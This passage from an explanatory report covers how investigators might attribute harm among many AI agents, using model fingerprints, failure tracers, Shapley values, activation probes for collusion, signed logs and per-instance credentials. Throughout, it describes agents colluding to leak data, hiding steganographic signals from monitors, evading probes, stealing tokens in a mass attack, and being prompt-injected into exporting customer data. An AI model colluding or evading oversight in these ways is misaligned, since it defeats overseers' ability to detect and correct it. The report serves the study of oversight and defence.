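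*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies models by the errors they make, and how they try to repair them, when copying awkward strings into a tool that rejects any formatting error. Models with different tokenizers tend to make different errors, and the order in which a model tries repairs can separate two sizes of the same model. With 50 strings, the method picked the right model out of six 96% of the time, even though the substitute models had instructions to pose as GPT-4o. A classifier based on writing style was right only 30% of the time. For two Llama models with the same tokenizer, using only the first error did no better than chance, but adding the repairs raised accuracy to 93%.

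Both methods require the investigator to give the agent special tasks. They can show which model is behind a running service, but they can't be applied directly to an old log without such tasks. Fingerprints can also be forged. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a provider could tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

### Why a shared trait cannot name a copy

White and colleagues treat two conversations as coming from the same agent if they share a model and a system prompt. By that definition, a thousand copies of a model running with the same prompt are one agent, and a perfect fingerprint would match all of them equally well.

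More text wouldn't help. Suppose copies *i* and *j* have the same weights, instructions and context. Each is then equally likely to write any given text *x*, so the text leaves the odds between them unchanged:

$$\frac{P(i\mid x)}{P(j\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid i)}{P(x\mid j)}\times\frac{P(i)}{P(j)}=\frac{P(i)}{P(j)}$$

If all the copies shared a key and the company started with a thousand equally likely suspects, it would still have a thousand after reading a million words. Giving each copy its own key would help the company narrow the list, because a text that fits one copy's key is unlikely to fit another's.

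In practice, copies soon have different contexts because they do different tasks and read different files. A copy may mention a fact that only it had seen, which can be good evidence against it unless the copies share a memory or exchange messages.

A fingerprint can still shorten the list of suspects when a group uses more than one model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about a tenth of the agents on the Hugging Face attackers' message board, so recognising its style in an unsigned message would have ruled out most of the agents but left more than a hundred.

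An overseer could make the copies easier to tell apart by giving each a different system prompt, but White and colleagues' results suggest that small differences wouldn't be enough. Their classifiers could tell a prompt from a short summary of it with nearly 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell below 80% when the second prompt was a paraphrase. When the classifiers had to choose among many prompts instead of two, accuracy barely exceeded 63%. Prompts different enough to identify a thousand copies might also change how the copies do their work. A key that only affects choices between equally good words or actions is meant to avoid this problem.

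## Finding the responsible agent from logs and internal activations

Suppose the merger company's log is complete and every entry names the right instance. It shows that agent A copied the merger price into shared notes, agent B removed the notes' "confidential" label, agent C published them, and agent D deleted them the next morning. C had standing instructions to publish any notes without the label.

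The company now knows who did what, but not who was responsible for the leak. C made the price public but may not have known it was secret. B may have removed the label by mistake, and D acted only after the price was out. The company still has to work out which actions made a difference and what each agent was trying to do.

### The earliest decisive error

Developers face a milder version of this problem when a team of honest agents gets a task wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ^(*i*,*t*) be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if

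$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause, and the agent that made it is the responsible one.

Researchers built the Who&When dataset to test whether AI models could find the agent responsible for a failure. It has 184 labelled failures from 127 teams of agents, most of which an algorithm had assembled to answer a particular question. Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled these by discussion, so the labels involve some judgement.

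The researchers tried three ways of using a model as the investigator. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time. Even advanced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not accurate enough for practical use.

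### Tracers trained on failures

Later researchers trained models specifically for this task. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced more than 2,000 labelled failures without human annotators. In each failed run, an AI analyst that knew the correct answer proposed a small correction at each step in turn, and the software reran the rest of the task after each correction until one led to success. In each successful run, the software corrupted one action and checked whether the run then failed. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find the decisive step from the log.

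*GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) adds a map of which outputs each agent used. In the paper's example, an agent retrieves outdated data at step 2, three others pass it on, and the contradiction appears only at step 18. An investigator who follows the order of events may blame step 18, but the map traces the error back to step 2. However, the map relies largely on agents to state which earlier outputs they used, and a colluder could leave one out.

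The table gives GraphTracer's comparison of the two tools on Who&When, without access to the correct answers.

| Tool | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One | Right agent, generated teams | Right step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 38.3% |
| GraphTracer | 69.7% | 28.0% | 67.4% | 44.4% |

With the correct answers, GraphTracer's best scores rose to 76.6% for the agent and 50.0% for the step. However, GraphTracer also reports improvements of 18.18% over Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.21% over DeepSeek R1, the same figures AgenTracer reports. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match to the second decimal place, so there is reason to be cautious about GraphTracer's other results too.

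Even if their reported results are taken at face value, these tools would name the wrong agent in about a third of cases. They were also trained on accidental failures, and each artificial failure in their training data began with a single fault, so the training would not teach them to recognise several agents working together.

### Harm that several agents cause together

The definition can fail to identify a responsible agent when agents collude. Suppose two agents each post the merger price on a different public website. Correcting either post leaves the other in place, so neither is decisive and neither agent counts as responsible, just as under a strict but-for test.

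The result depends on what happens after the correction. AgenTracer reruns the later steps, so a determined colluder would post the price again. Zhang, Yin and colleagues are more ambiguous. They write that later actions change "accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means the second agent also behaves properly, correcting the first post prevents the leak, and the rule assigns responsibility to whichever agent posted first.

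A different problem arises when a leak requires several agents to act. In the opening example, A copies the price, B removes the label and C publishes the notes. Omitting any one of these actions would keep the price secret, so all three are decisive, but the rule identifies only A because it acted first. A coalition that knew the rule could have an expendable member take the first step.

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoid this dependence on timing. Imagine that the agents join the group one at a time, and note how much each changes the outcome when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders of joining. If *v*(*S*) is 1 when the agents in set *S* would cause the leak and 0 when they wouldn't, agent *i*'s value among *n* agents is

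$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

When two agents can each leak the price alone, whichever joins first causes the leak and the other adds nothing. Each is first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a value of ½. When A, B and C must all act, the leak happens only when the last of them joins. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a value of ⅓.

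The values can also be unequal. Suppose one agent supplies the price and two others both publish it, though one publisher would have been enough. The supplier completes the leak in four of the six possible orders, and each publisher completes it in one.

| Situation | Agent named by the earliest-step rule | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents each post the price | None | ½ each |
| A, B and C must all act | A | ⅓ each |
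| One agent supplies the price; two others both publish it | The supplier | ⅔ for the supplier, ⅙ for each publisher |

These values spread responsibility more sensibly, but an overseer can't always tell from them whether stopping one agent would have prevented the leak. Three agents that could each leak the price alone would also get ⅓ each, but stopping one of them would not prevent the leak, whereas stopping A, B or C would have. The values also shrink as a coalition grows, because they always add up to 1 for a leak that happened. If the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had been interchangeable, each would have a value of 1/700.

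Calculating the values exactly requires knowing what every possible subset of agents would have done. Ten agents have 1,024 subsets, and a thousand have about 10³⁰¹. The company could instead estimate the values by adding agents in randomly sampled orders. With 400 orders, it could estimate a value of 0.1 to within about 0.03. If adding agents never prevents a leak, it could find the agent that completes the leak in each order with about ten reruns, by repeatedly halving the range of positions to search. The 400 orders would still take around 4,000 reruns, many with hundreds of agents. Also, only one agent gets credit in each order, so with 700 interchangeable attackers, 400 orders would leave at least 300 with an estimated value of zero.

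The reruns may not be reliable either, because agents can behave differently each time. The company must also decide how to leave an agent out. If it deletes the agent, another may take over its work, but if it substitutes an honest copy, that copy might report the others.

Even exact values would measure only each agent's effect on the outcome, so C would get ⅓ even if it had innocently followed its instructions. D would get nothing for destroying the notes, and neither would an agent that tried to leak the price and failed. The company could count D's part by redefining the harm as a leak whose source had been deleted. All four agents would then be necessary, and each would get ¼. But no definition of the harm would show whether C knew the price was secret.

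### Looking for collusion in activations

C's transcript might reveal what it knew, but a careful colluder would keep its plans out of its messages. Its activations may still carry traces of those plans. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, an Oxford-led study, looks for such traces with probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input. The researchers recorded activations from agents they had told to collude and from honest agents, then found the direction that best separated the two groups. An agent's score measures how far its activations point in that direction.

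The researchers tested the method on their own benchmark, NARCBench, which has three parts. The first, Core, contains 50 committee decisions, each run once with two colluders among four agents and once with none. In one decision, a hospital committee chooses which of two patients should receive a liver. The colluders learn that the hospital's largest donor favours the patient with the weaker medical case, and they agree in private to argue for that patient on medical grounds.

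The probes learned only from these committees, and the other two parts, Transfer and Stego, tested them on unfamiliar situations. Transfer has 72 runs in six settings, including a code review where one colluder submits a program with a security flaw and another praises it. In Stego, two of four blackjack players secretly count cards. One signals through ordinary table talk whether the remaining cards are favourable, and the other bets accordingly. Each pair invents its own code, and in one game complaining about the weather meant the cards were bad.

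The study combines the agents' signals in five ways. The table shows each method's AUC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing) as a range across the four models tested.

| Method | What it measures | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the group | 0.56–0.90 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest | 0.65–0.92 | 0.40–0.99 |
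| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier's verdict on the scores' average, range and variance and the Deception Split | 0.64–0.93 | 0.65–1.00 |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier's verdict on all the agents' activations, arranged from highest score to lowest | 0.62–0.89 | 0.77–1.00 |
| Activation Alignment | How similar the agents' activations are, averaged over every pair | 0.48–0.73 | 0.76–1.00 |

If four agents scored 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, Peak Suspicion would be 2.1 and Deception Split would be 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.0. Peak Suspicion needs only one agent to stand out, while Deception Split assumes exactly two colluders. Activation Alignment relies on the idea that sending and receiving hidden signals changes how agents represent the same conversation, and it doesn't use the scores.

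### Where performance falls

The best method reached an AUC of 1.00 on Core for every model, and 0.99 or 1.00 on Stego. On Transfer, the best method's average ranged from 0.93 for Llama 3.1 70B down to 0.72 for GPT-OSS 20B. These figures somewhat overstate how well the approach would work in practice, because an overseer would have to choose a method before knowing which one worked best. For example, Deception Split was nearly the best method for Llama on Transfer, but did worse than guessing on GPT-OSS's blackjack games.

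Results also varied between the settings in Transfer. With Qwen3-32B, Peak Suspicion perfectly separated collusive code reviews from honest ones. But it scored only 0.32 on a software-release process where one colluder hid a flaw and another wrote tests that missed it. A score that low means honest runs usually looked more suspicious than collusive ones.

Peak Suspicion's average on Transfer fell from 0.84 to 0.51 when the researchers put two colluders among eight agents instead of four. The blackjack results stayed almost perfect, but they come from only 20 honest games per model. Even with no false alarms in 20 games, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

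The probes' advantage over text monitors is also smaller when the monitors are given examples of collusion. In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, co-author Carissa Cullen says that Claude Sonnet 5, told to look for suspicious behaviour, flagged every blackjack game, honest or not. But the study reports that Claude classified all 40 games correctly after seeing examples of card counting. With examples from the committees instead, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive games and raised no false alarms. The table talk therefore contained usable evidence, but the probes could detect this form of collusion without having seen it before.

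All these colluders had instructions to collude. The researchers also tried the probes on pairs of agents that had to approve or reject each other's work, even though a software bug stopped them from sending enough text for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The best of the five methods reached an AUC of 0.73, and three did no better than chance. Some of the agents that approved may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded, so it isn't clear how much collusion there was to find.

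### Naming the members

Every NARCBench score above measures whether a group contains colluders. By design, the study doesn't test whether the scores can identify which agents are colluding. An overseer could suspect the agents with the highest scores, but the study doesn't report how often that would be right.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* does test this, using NARCBench's committee scenarios with three to eight agents. One of its methods compares each possible set of suspects *C* with everyone else:

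$$S(C)=\frac{\bar{x}_C-\bar{x}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C|+1/(n-|C|)}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the average scores of the named agents and the rest, and the denominator adjusts for the sizes of the two groups. For the scores 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, naming only the top agent gives a ratio of 1.39, naming the top two gives 2.00, and naming the top three gives 1.50. The method selects the top two because their ratio is the largest. The number of colluding agents doesn't have to be specified in advance. For any given number of suspects, the highest scorers always form the best set, so a group of a thousand agents requires only 999 comparisons.

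The study measures accuracy by dividing the number of colluders correctly named by the number of agents that were named, colluded, or both. If three agents colluded and the method named two of them and one innocent agent, it would score 2/4, or 0.5. With the study's best probe, the method scored 1.00 before the committee voted, so it named the right agents almost every time. A classifier that used only the agents' messages scored 0.56, and the better of two AI judges scored 0.29.

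### Being told to collude and deciding to collude

That perfect score mostly reflects which agents had received the instruction to collude. The same study gave some agents the colluders' instruction along with a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe built using NARCBench's method could not tell these agents from real colluders (AUC 0.46).

A better probe, trained on examples that included refusals, separated the two groups perfectly. Its AUC fell to 0.61 when the activations were recalculated without the instruction and the private messages in the agents' context, though part of this drop may have come from giving the probe unfamiliar input. On two other models and in a code-review task, the AUC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80. But with the instruction in context, the probe flagged 59% of the runs in which the instructed agents never acted on the instruction.

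The Oxford researchers varied the wording of the instructions and gave all four agents the same final prompt. They also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. These checks make it unlikely that the main probe relied on particular phrases. But the colluders' instructions were still in their context when the researchers recorded the activations, and neither half of the control group had such instructions. The researchers had also discarded 14 of the 50 collusive committee runs because the colluders didn't follow through, so the training data contained almost no agents that received instructions to collude and ignored them.

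*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* also objects that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote, by which point checking for votes for the colluders' option is enough to give an AUC of 0.99. The Oxford paper is unclear on this point. According to one appendix, the committee activations come from the three rounds of discussion, but according to another, they come from the final vote.

An agent's own decision whether to collude leaves some trace in its activations. When agents received identical instructions and could choose whether to join, a probe trained on their choices still separated colluders from refusers after the instructions were gone, with an AUC of 0.73. Used as a monitor, the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The agents it most often flagged by mistake were coordinating honestly in private.

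The researchers also fine-tuned some copies of the model to pursue the colluders' goal without any instruction. The probe trained on instructed agents separated these copies from honestly fine-tuned ones with an AUC of 0.995, which is evidence that it detects more than instructions. But at the usual alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% of the runs with honestly fine-tuned copies.

For the merger company, a probe that mainly detects exposure to a plan could still be useful. If someone had slipped the agents an instruction to collude, the probe might show which agents received it, and the log would show which of them then acted. The company would need both. On a message board like the one the Hugging Face attackers used, hundreds of agents might read a proposal and ignore it, and the probe could flag them all.

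### Access and evasion

Using probes requires access to the activations of every agent in the group. Oxford Engineering notes that developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone running an open-weight model (one whose weights are public). A company that rents a model through an API would need the provider to run the probes. The activations don't have to be saved while the agents are running, because anyone with the same weights and an agent's exact context can recalculate them later. METR could not have recalculated them for most of the Hugging Face attackers, since OpenAI had cut off access to their model. Recalculating activations from a falsified transcript would also give misleading results.

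Agents that know about the probes may be able to weaken them. When the Oxford researchers told agents that they were being evaluated, Deception Split's average AUC on unfamiliar settings fell from 0.89 to 0.82. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, telling agents that a monitor was examining their internal states reduced the share of attempts it caught from 87% to 71%. The share fell to 55% when the colluders were also told to evade the monitor. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, so lowering the alarm threshold recovered much of it. Agents trained against the probe might learn to evade it more effectively than these agents, which were only told to.

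## Signed records and the problem of shared credentials

The merger company's log reliably showed who did what only because every entry named the right instance. An agent that could edit the log, or act under another agent's name, could make those entries wrong. Digital signatures offer some protection. Each agent holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The agents that posed as moderators on the German wiki would have needed the moderators' private keys to sign messages as them.

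### How a signed log exposes a contradiction

A signature proves that a key holder sent a message, but not that it told everyone the same thing. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes an accountability system for networks of machines that may not trust one another. In its example, a server with 10 units of storage promises 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each promise looks reasonable alone, and the server could keep two logs with one promise in each.

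PeerReview prevents this by chaining the log entries together. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. The hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_k = H\bigl(h_{k-1}\,\|\,s_k\,\|\,t_k\,\|\,H(c_k)\bigr)$$

Here $s_k$ is the entry's number, $t_k$ its type and $c_k$ its content, and ‖ means joining the parts. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. With each message, the server sends a signed statement of its latest entry number and hash, which commits the server to every log entry up to that point.

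Suppose the two clients compare their signed hashes and find that the server has signed two different ones for entry 16. Only the server's key could have produced both signatures, so the server must have kept two histories. If the signed hashes belong to entries 16 and 19, an auditor can ask the server for the entries in between. Only an honest server, with a single log, can supply entries that connect the two hashes. Anyone can check this evidence without trusting the person who presents it.

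A machine that receives a message must also return a signed hash showing that it has logged the message, so it can't later deny receiving it. It also can't invent a message from another machine, because the log entry must include the sender's signature.

### Witnesses and replay

Each machine in PeerReview has several others as its witnesses. They collect the machine's signed hashes and periodically request its log. To replay the log, a witness starts a reference copy of the machine's software from a saved state, feeds it the recorded inputs and compares the copy's outputs with those in the log. A mismatch proves that the machine departed from its software. If a machine doesn't answer, the witnesses only suspect it, because the network may be slow, and they drop the suspicion if it answers later.

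Haeberlen and colleagues prove that honest machines never expose another honest machine or suspect it forever. They also prove that if a faulty machine's misconduct affects an honest one, every honest machine eventually exposes, or permanently suspects, at least one of the machines involved. As with a fingerprinting code, this second guarantee covers only one culprit. For example, a faulty client might request more storage than the rules allow, and a colluding server might hide the request. The client may then escape even though the server risks exposure.

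The second guarantee requires every faulty machine to have at least one honest witness. If 100 of a thousand agents might collude, each agent needs 100 witnesses to ensure that at least one is honest. Far fewer are enough if the company chooses them at random and accepts a small risk. If a share φ of *N* agents collude and each agent has ψ witnesses, the chance that any agent has only colluding witnesses is at most about *N*φ^ψ. To keep that risk to one in a million with a thousand agents, each agent needs 9 witnesses if a tenth of the agents collude and 30 if half do. *PeerReview* used a hash function to assign witnesses so that colluders could not choose their own, according to notes from its 2007 presentation.

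This calculation assumes that the witnesses act independently, but copies of one model may not. If a proposal to collude persuades one copy, it may persuade all nine witnesses. The company could reduce this risk by using a different model, or ordinary software, for the witnesses.

Honest witnesses, however many there are, can't see messages that colluders exchange only among themselves, or tell whether a machine has truthfully reported something from outside the network. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale.

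### How many culprits ten replicas can reveal

Signed contradictions can sometimes expose several colluders at once. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies groups of machines, called replicas, that vote to keep identical records, as some blockchains do. A common design has 3*t* + 1 replicas and works correctly if at most *t* are dishonest. With ten replicas, *t* is 3 and a decision needs seven votes.

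Suppose two honest replicas record different decisions from the same round, each backed by seven signed votes. Two groups of seven among ten replicas must share at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 members, and an honest replica votes only once per round. The two lists of signatures therefore prove that at least four replicas signed contradictory votes.

Colluders can make the contradiction less obvious by spreading it over two rounds. Four colluders and three honest replicas first vote for one decision. In a later round, the leader asks the replicas which decision they last supported and needs seven answers. The four colluders falsely report an older decision, and the other three honest replicas, which missed the vote, truthfully report an older one too. The group can then approve a different decision. Comparing the seven votes with the seven answers again identifies the four colluders, because only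 they signed both a vote and an answer.

| Dishonest replicas out of ten | Can they break agreement? | Culprits that signed records can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No | – |
| 4 | Yes | All 4 |
| 5 or 6 | Yes | At least 4 |
| 7 or more | Yes | None guaranteed |

The guarantee fails with seven colluders because they can approve a decision without anyone else. They can hold the crucial round among themselves and never show an honest replica the signed answers that incriminate them. With six, at least one honest replica has to vote in every round, so it receives those answers.

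Small design details also affect who can be proved guilty. In one protocol, leaving a single round number out of each vote reduces the number of provable culprits from four to one. Sheng and colleagues also show that protocols designed to survive dishonesty by just under half the replicas can guarantee proof against at most one culprit when that limit is exceeded. Some widely used systems protect only against crashes, so one dishonest machine can break agreement. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) shows how to modify many such systems so that an audit can name at least one culprit and provide proof against everyone it names.

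Proof can also fail with only four colluders if the replicas authenticate their votes with a secret shared by sender and recipient instead of with signatures. The recipient knows the vote is genuine but can't prove it to anyone else, because it could have produced the same authentication code itself. Sheng and colleagues construct two scenarios with different colluders but identical records, so an accusation that is correct in one scenario is false in the other.

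### Why replay doesn't suit language models

These methods work best when everyone can agree in advance on exactly what an honest machine would do. PeerReview assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A language model usually draws each token at random, so an honest agent replayed from the same state may write something different. The company could record and reuse the random draws, but it would also need the same weights, software and context.

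Even a perfect replay wouldn't detect collusion. The obvious reference copy for an AI agent is the same model with the same context. If the original leaked the merger price, the copy would leak it too, and the witness would find no mismatch. Replay could still show that someone had altered the agent's messages or secretly replaced the model.

If the company instead checked agents against fixed rules, such as a ban on publishing notes labelled "confidential", agent C in the previous example would pass, because agent B had already removed the label. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they distinguish the letter of a protocol from its spirit.

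An agent can also leak the merger price without contradicting itself, by sending it to a single website. The signature on that message identifies the key used to sign it, so the signature's value as evidence depends on who could use that key.

### When several agents can use one key

If *k* agents hold the same key and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 1/*k* chance of being the signer. More signatures don't change this, just as more text doesn't separate agents that share a watermark key. How the agents came to share the key affects whom the record wrongly implicates and what other evidence might help.

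Companies often share a credential deliberately, as OpenAI did with the one for its package repository. The log then points to the account's owner or to everyone who uses the account. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) lists shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens as obstacles to attribution. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that uses an employee's token to reach a customer database. A malicious web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list at 2 a.m., and the security log shows a legitimate export by the employee. The company could clear the employee with the agent's transcript, or with a record of which machine made the request.

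A colluder may also lend its credential willingly. The log then attributes the borrower's action to the lender. Naming the lender isn't a false accusation in the usual sense, because it belongs to the coalition, but investigators miss the borrower. They can look for a message that contains the key, use of the key in two places at once, and a gap in the lender's transcript where the command should be. These clues are harder to find if the lender keeps the key and signs whatever the borrower sends it.

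When an agent uses a stolen credential, the log attributes the thief's actions to the innocent owner. PeerReview could make this worse, because it assumes that nobody can forge an honest machine's signature. The thief's signed messages would refer to log entries that the owner doesn't have. Witnesses would ask the owner for those entries, fail to get them and conclude that the owner had kept two logs, giving them cryptographic "proof" against an innocent agent. An independent copy of the owner's transcript could clear the owner, as could evidence that the requests came from a machine the owner had never used. A theft report helps most if the owner made it before the misconduct, because an agent that willingly lent its key could also claim afterwards that the key was stolen.

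Finally, an agent or its operator may create many new credentials. The log then shows many users who may not exist, or who may be real people whose details somebody else used to register. Creating extra identities also undermines voting and witnessing. An agent that controlled seven of the ten replicas' identities could break agreement alone and leave no proof. Investigators have to look past the names to what the accounts have in common, such as who created them, who paid for them and when they were active.

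### A campaign with 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a large case of this kind. On 23 February, the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model, Claude, by training their own models on its outputs (distillation). The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, about 670 each on average.

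| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts; request metadata |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

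Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, received supporting evidence from other companies that had seen the same actors. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, the accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. A sudden shift across many accounts is good evidence of common control, though a single customer switching to a new model would not be suspicious.

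Much of the evidence is suspicious only in aggregate. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might send. It became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Removing one account would barely weaken the case that a campaign existed, but the pattern may be little help in determining whether that particular account took part.

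The developers also bought access through resellers, which makes it riskier to accuse individuals. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it, so counting accounts doesn't show how many people or programs were behind them.

Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company. But identifying the researcher behind an account doesn't show which program or agent instance sent a given request, or whether a colleague also used the account. Anthropic also competes with the three companies it accuses and cites the campaigns in support of export controls. Its case against the companies is plausible, but it published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the case against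 any one account.

### Giving each instance its own key

The simplest remedy for deliberate sharing is to give every instance its own key. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each agent generate and keep a key, and that its credential work only with that key and normally expire soon. By contrast, a bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. Binding credentials to keys would have mattered in the Hugging Face attack, where agents posted stolen tokens for others to use.

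If the merger company replaced its thousand agents' keys every ten minutes, it would issue 144,000 a day, which software could easily handle. A thief would have at most ten minutes to use a stolen key, although an agent can do a lot in that time. The company would also have to keep the keys in separate software that signs for the agents, outside their context. Otherwise an agent could paste its key into a message, and an operator who copied a running instance would copy its key too.

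Separate keys also make the service that issues them a valuable target. The agents that stole the package repository's signing key in July could forge administrator credentials, and shorter expiry times would not have stopped them from forging more. The issuer must verify which instance is requesting a key, or a single agent could collect several.

A company can make keys harder to copy by storing them in a chip that signs messages but never releases the keys. Kühlewind and Birkholz combine signing with remote attestation, in which a machine supplies evidence of what software it was running and in what configuration. This requires suitable hardware and someone to check the evidence. If a hundred agents run on one machine, the company also needs a protected environment and a separate key for each, since a signature from a shared chip would identify only the machine.

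Binding a key to a machine prevents an agent from giving the key away, but not from acting for another agent. Suppose agent A uploads a file because agent B asked it to. The signature correctly shows that A's machine sent the file, but not that B asked for it or whether A knew what the file contained. A may have colluded by lending its access, or it may have innocently followed what looked like a normal request. To tell these apart, investigators need to know what A read before it acted. Goli recommends recording this, including messages from other agents.

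### Recording who delegated what

A delegation record can show that A acted for B, provided B asked through an official channel. One standard for this, RFC 8693 from January 2020, allows a single token to name both the person who delegated a task and the agent acting for them. In the customer-list example, the log would then show that an agent, not the employee, made the request. But Darinor points out that most agent systems still use only the employee's identity.

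Kühlewind and Birkholz propose recording each transfer of authority, including who gave it, who received it, what it allowed and when it expired. Later agents could add to the chain but not remove or reorder the names already in it. Outside services would make their own records of the requests they received, so investigators would not have to rely on the agents' accounts. In one of the draft's examples, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The records would help show whether the mistake lay with the traveller's agent, the booking agency's or the airline's.

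An independent log would issue a receipt for each important record to stop agents from altering it later. The draft recommends an independent recorder or log when a company runs both the agents and the software that records them. According to the draft, the design doesn't help if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of every part of the system collude.

Delegation across several companies is harder to verify. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) argues that each step should only be able to reduce an agent's authority, never increase it. With existing bearer tokens, the recipient often has to trust that the issuer enforced this, because the token doesn't prove it. The chain of delegation may also break when one step uses an older login method. On an IETF mailing list, the engineer Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which some steps rely on API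 keys or browser cookies.

Colluders can avoid the system by making their requests elsewhere. In the Hugging Face attack, agents assigned tasks on an unsanctioned message board, where no official software would have created a delegation record. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that an agent acted on its own initiative.

### Making a lent credential costly

A company could discourage agents from lending their keys by giving each agent one key for everything it is allowed to do, including spending its budget. An agent that lent its key would then give the borrower control of all the lender's work. The company could also hold a key's owner responsible for anything done with it, or require an outside operator to pay a deposit that it would lose if its agent's key were misused.

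These penalties might influence an operator but would do less to deter an agent willing to be sacrificed for its coalition. An agent could also sign individual messages for others without giving up control of the key. Strict responsibility is particularly harsh on victims of theft, and using a single key for everything would increase the damage a thief could do. The company could protect owners who promptly report a theft, but this would give colluders a reason to file false reports.

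### Standards work in late 2026

Many of these remedies depend on different companies' systems recognising one another's credentials. The main standards body involved is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. One of its working groups maintains OAuth, a widely used system that lets one application act for a user in another without the user's password. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the group met several times in September, and planned more meetings for October, to discuss whether OAuth's long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. The proposals under discussion were at different stages and were not standards.

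Another group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), works on identities for running software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a 2026 draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues from companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, applies WIMSE's work and OAuth to AI agents without defining new protocols. The IETF lists the draft as adopted by a working group and replaced by a WIMSE document, so it has more standing than a private proposal but isn't a finished standard.

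The two groups met jointly at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion there about OAuth's client identifiers, which have not always distinguished a piece of software from a particular running instance of it. An identifier that covers only the software would not tell the merger company's agents apart.

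Work on delegation records is less advanced. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session that could lead to a new working group. According to the request, existing logs and authorisation systems don't provide a common way to connect a user's intent, the chain of delegation and the resulting action. The IETF declined the first request on 6 July but held an AUDIT session at its November meeting. The September version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture was still an individual draft that no working group had endorsed.

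On 27 August, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published a blog post, Fisher (2026), *Back to the Future*, on why AI agents need "a strong identity foundation". The post doesn't impose requirements, so companies still have to decide how precisely to identify their agents.

### Privacy objections

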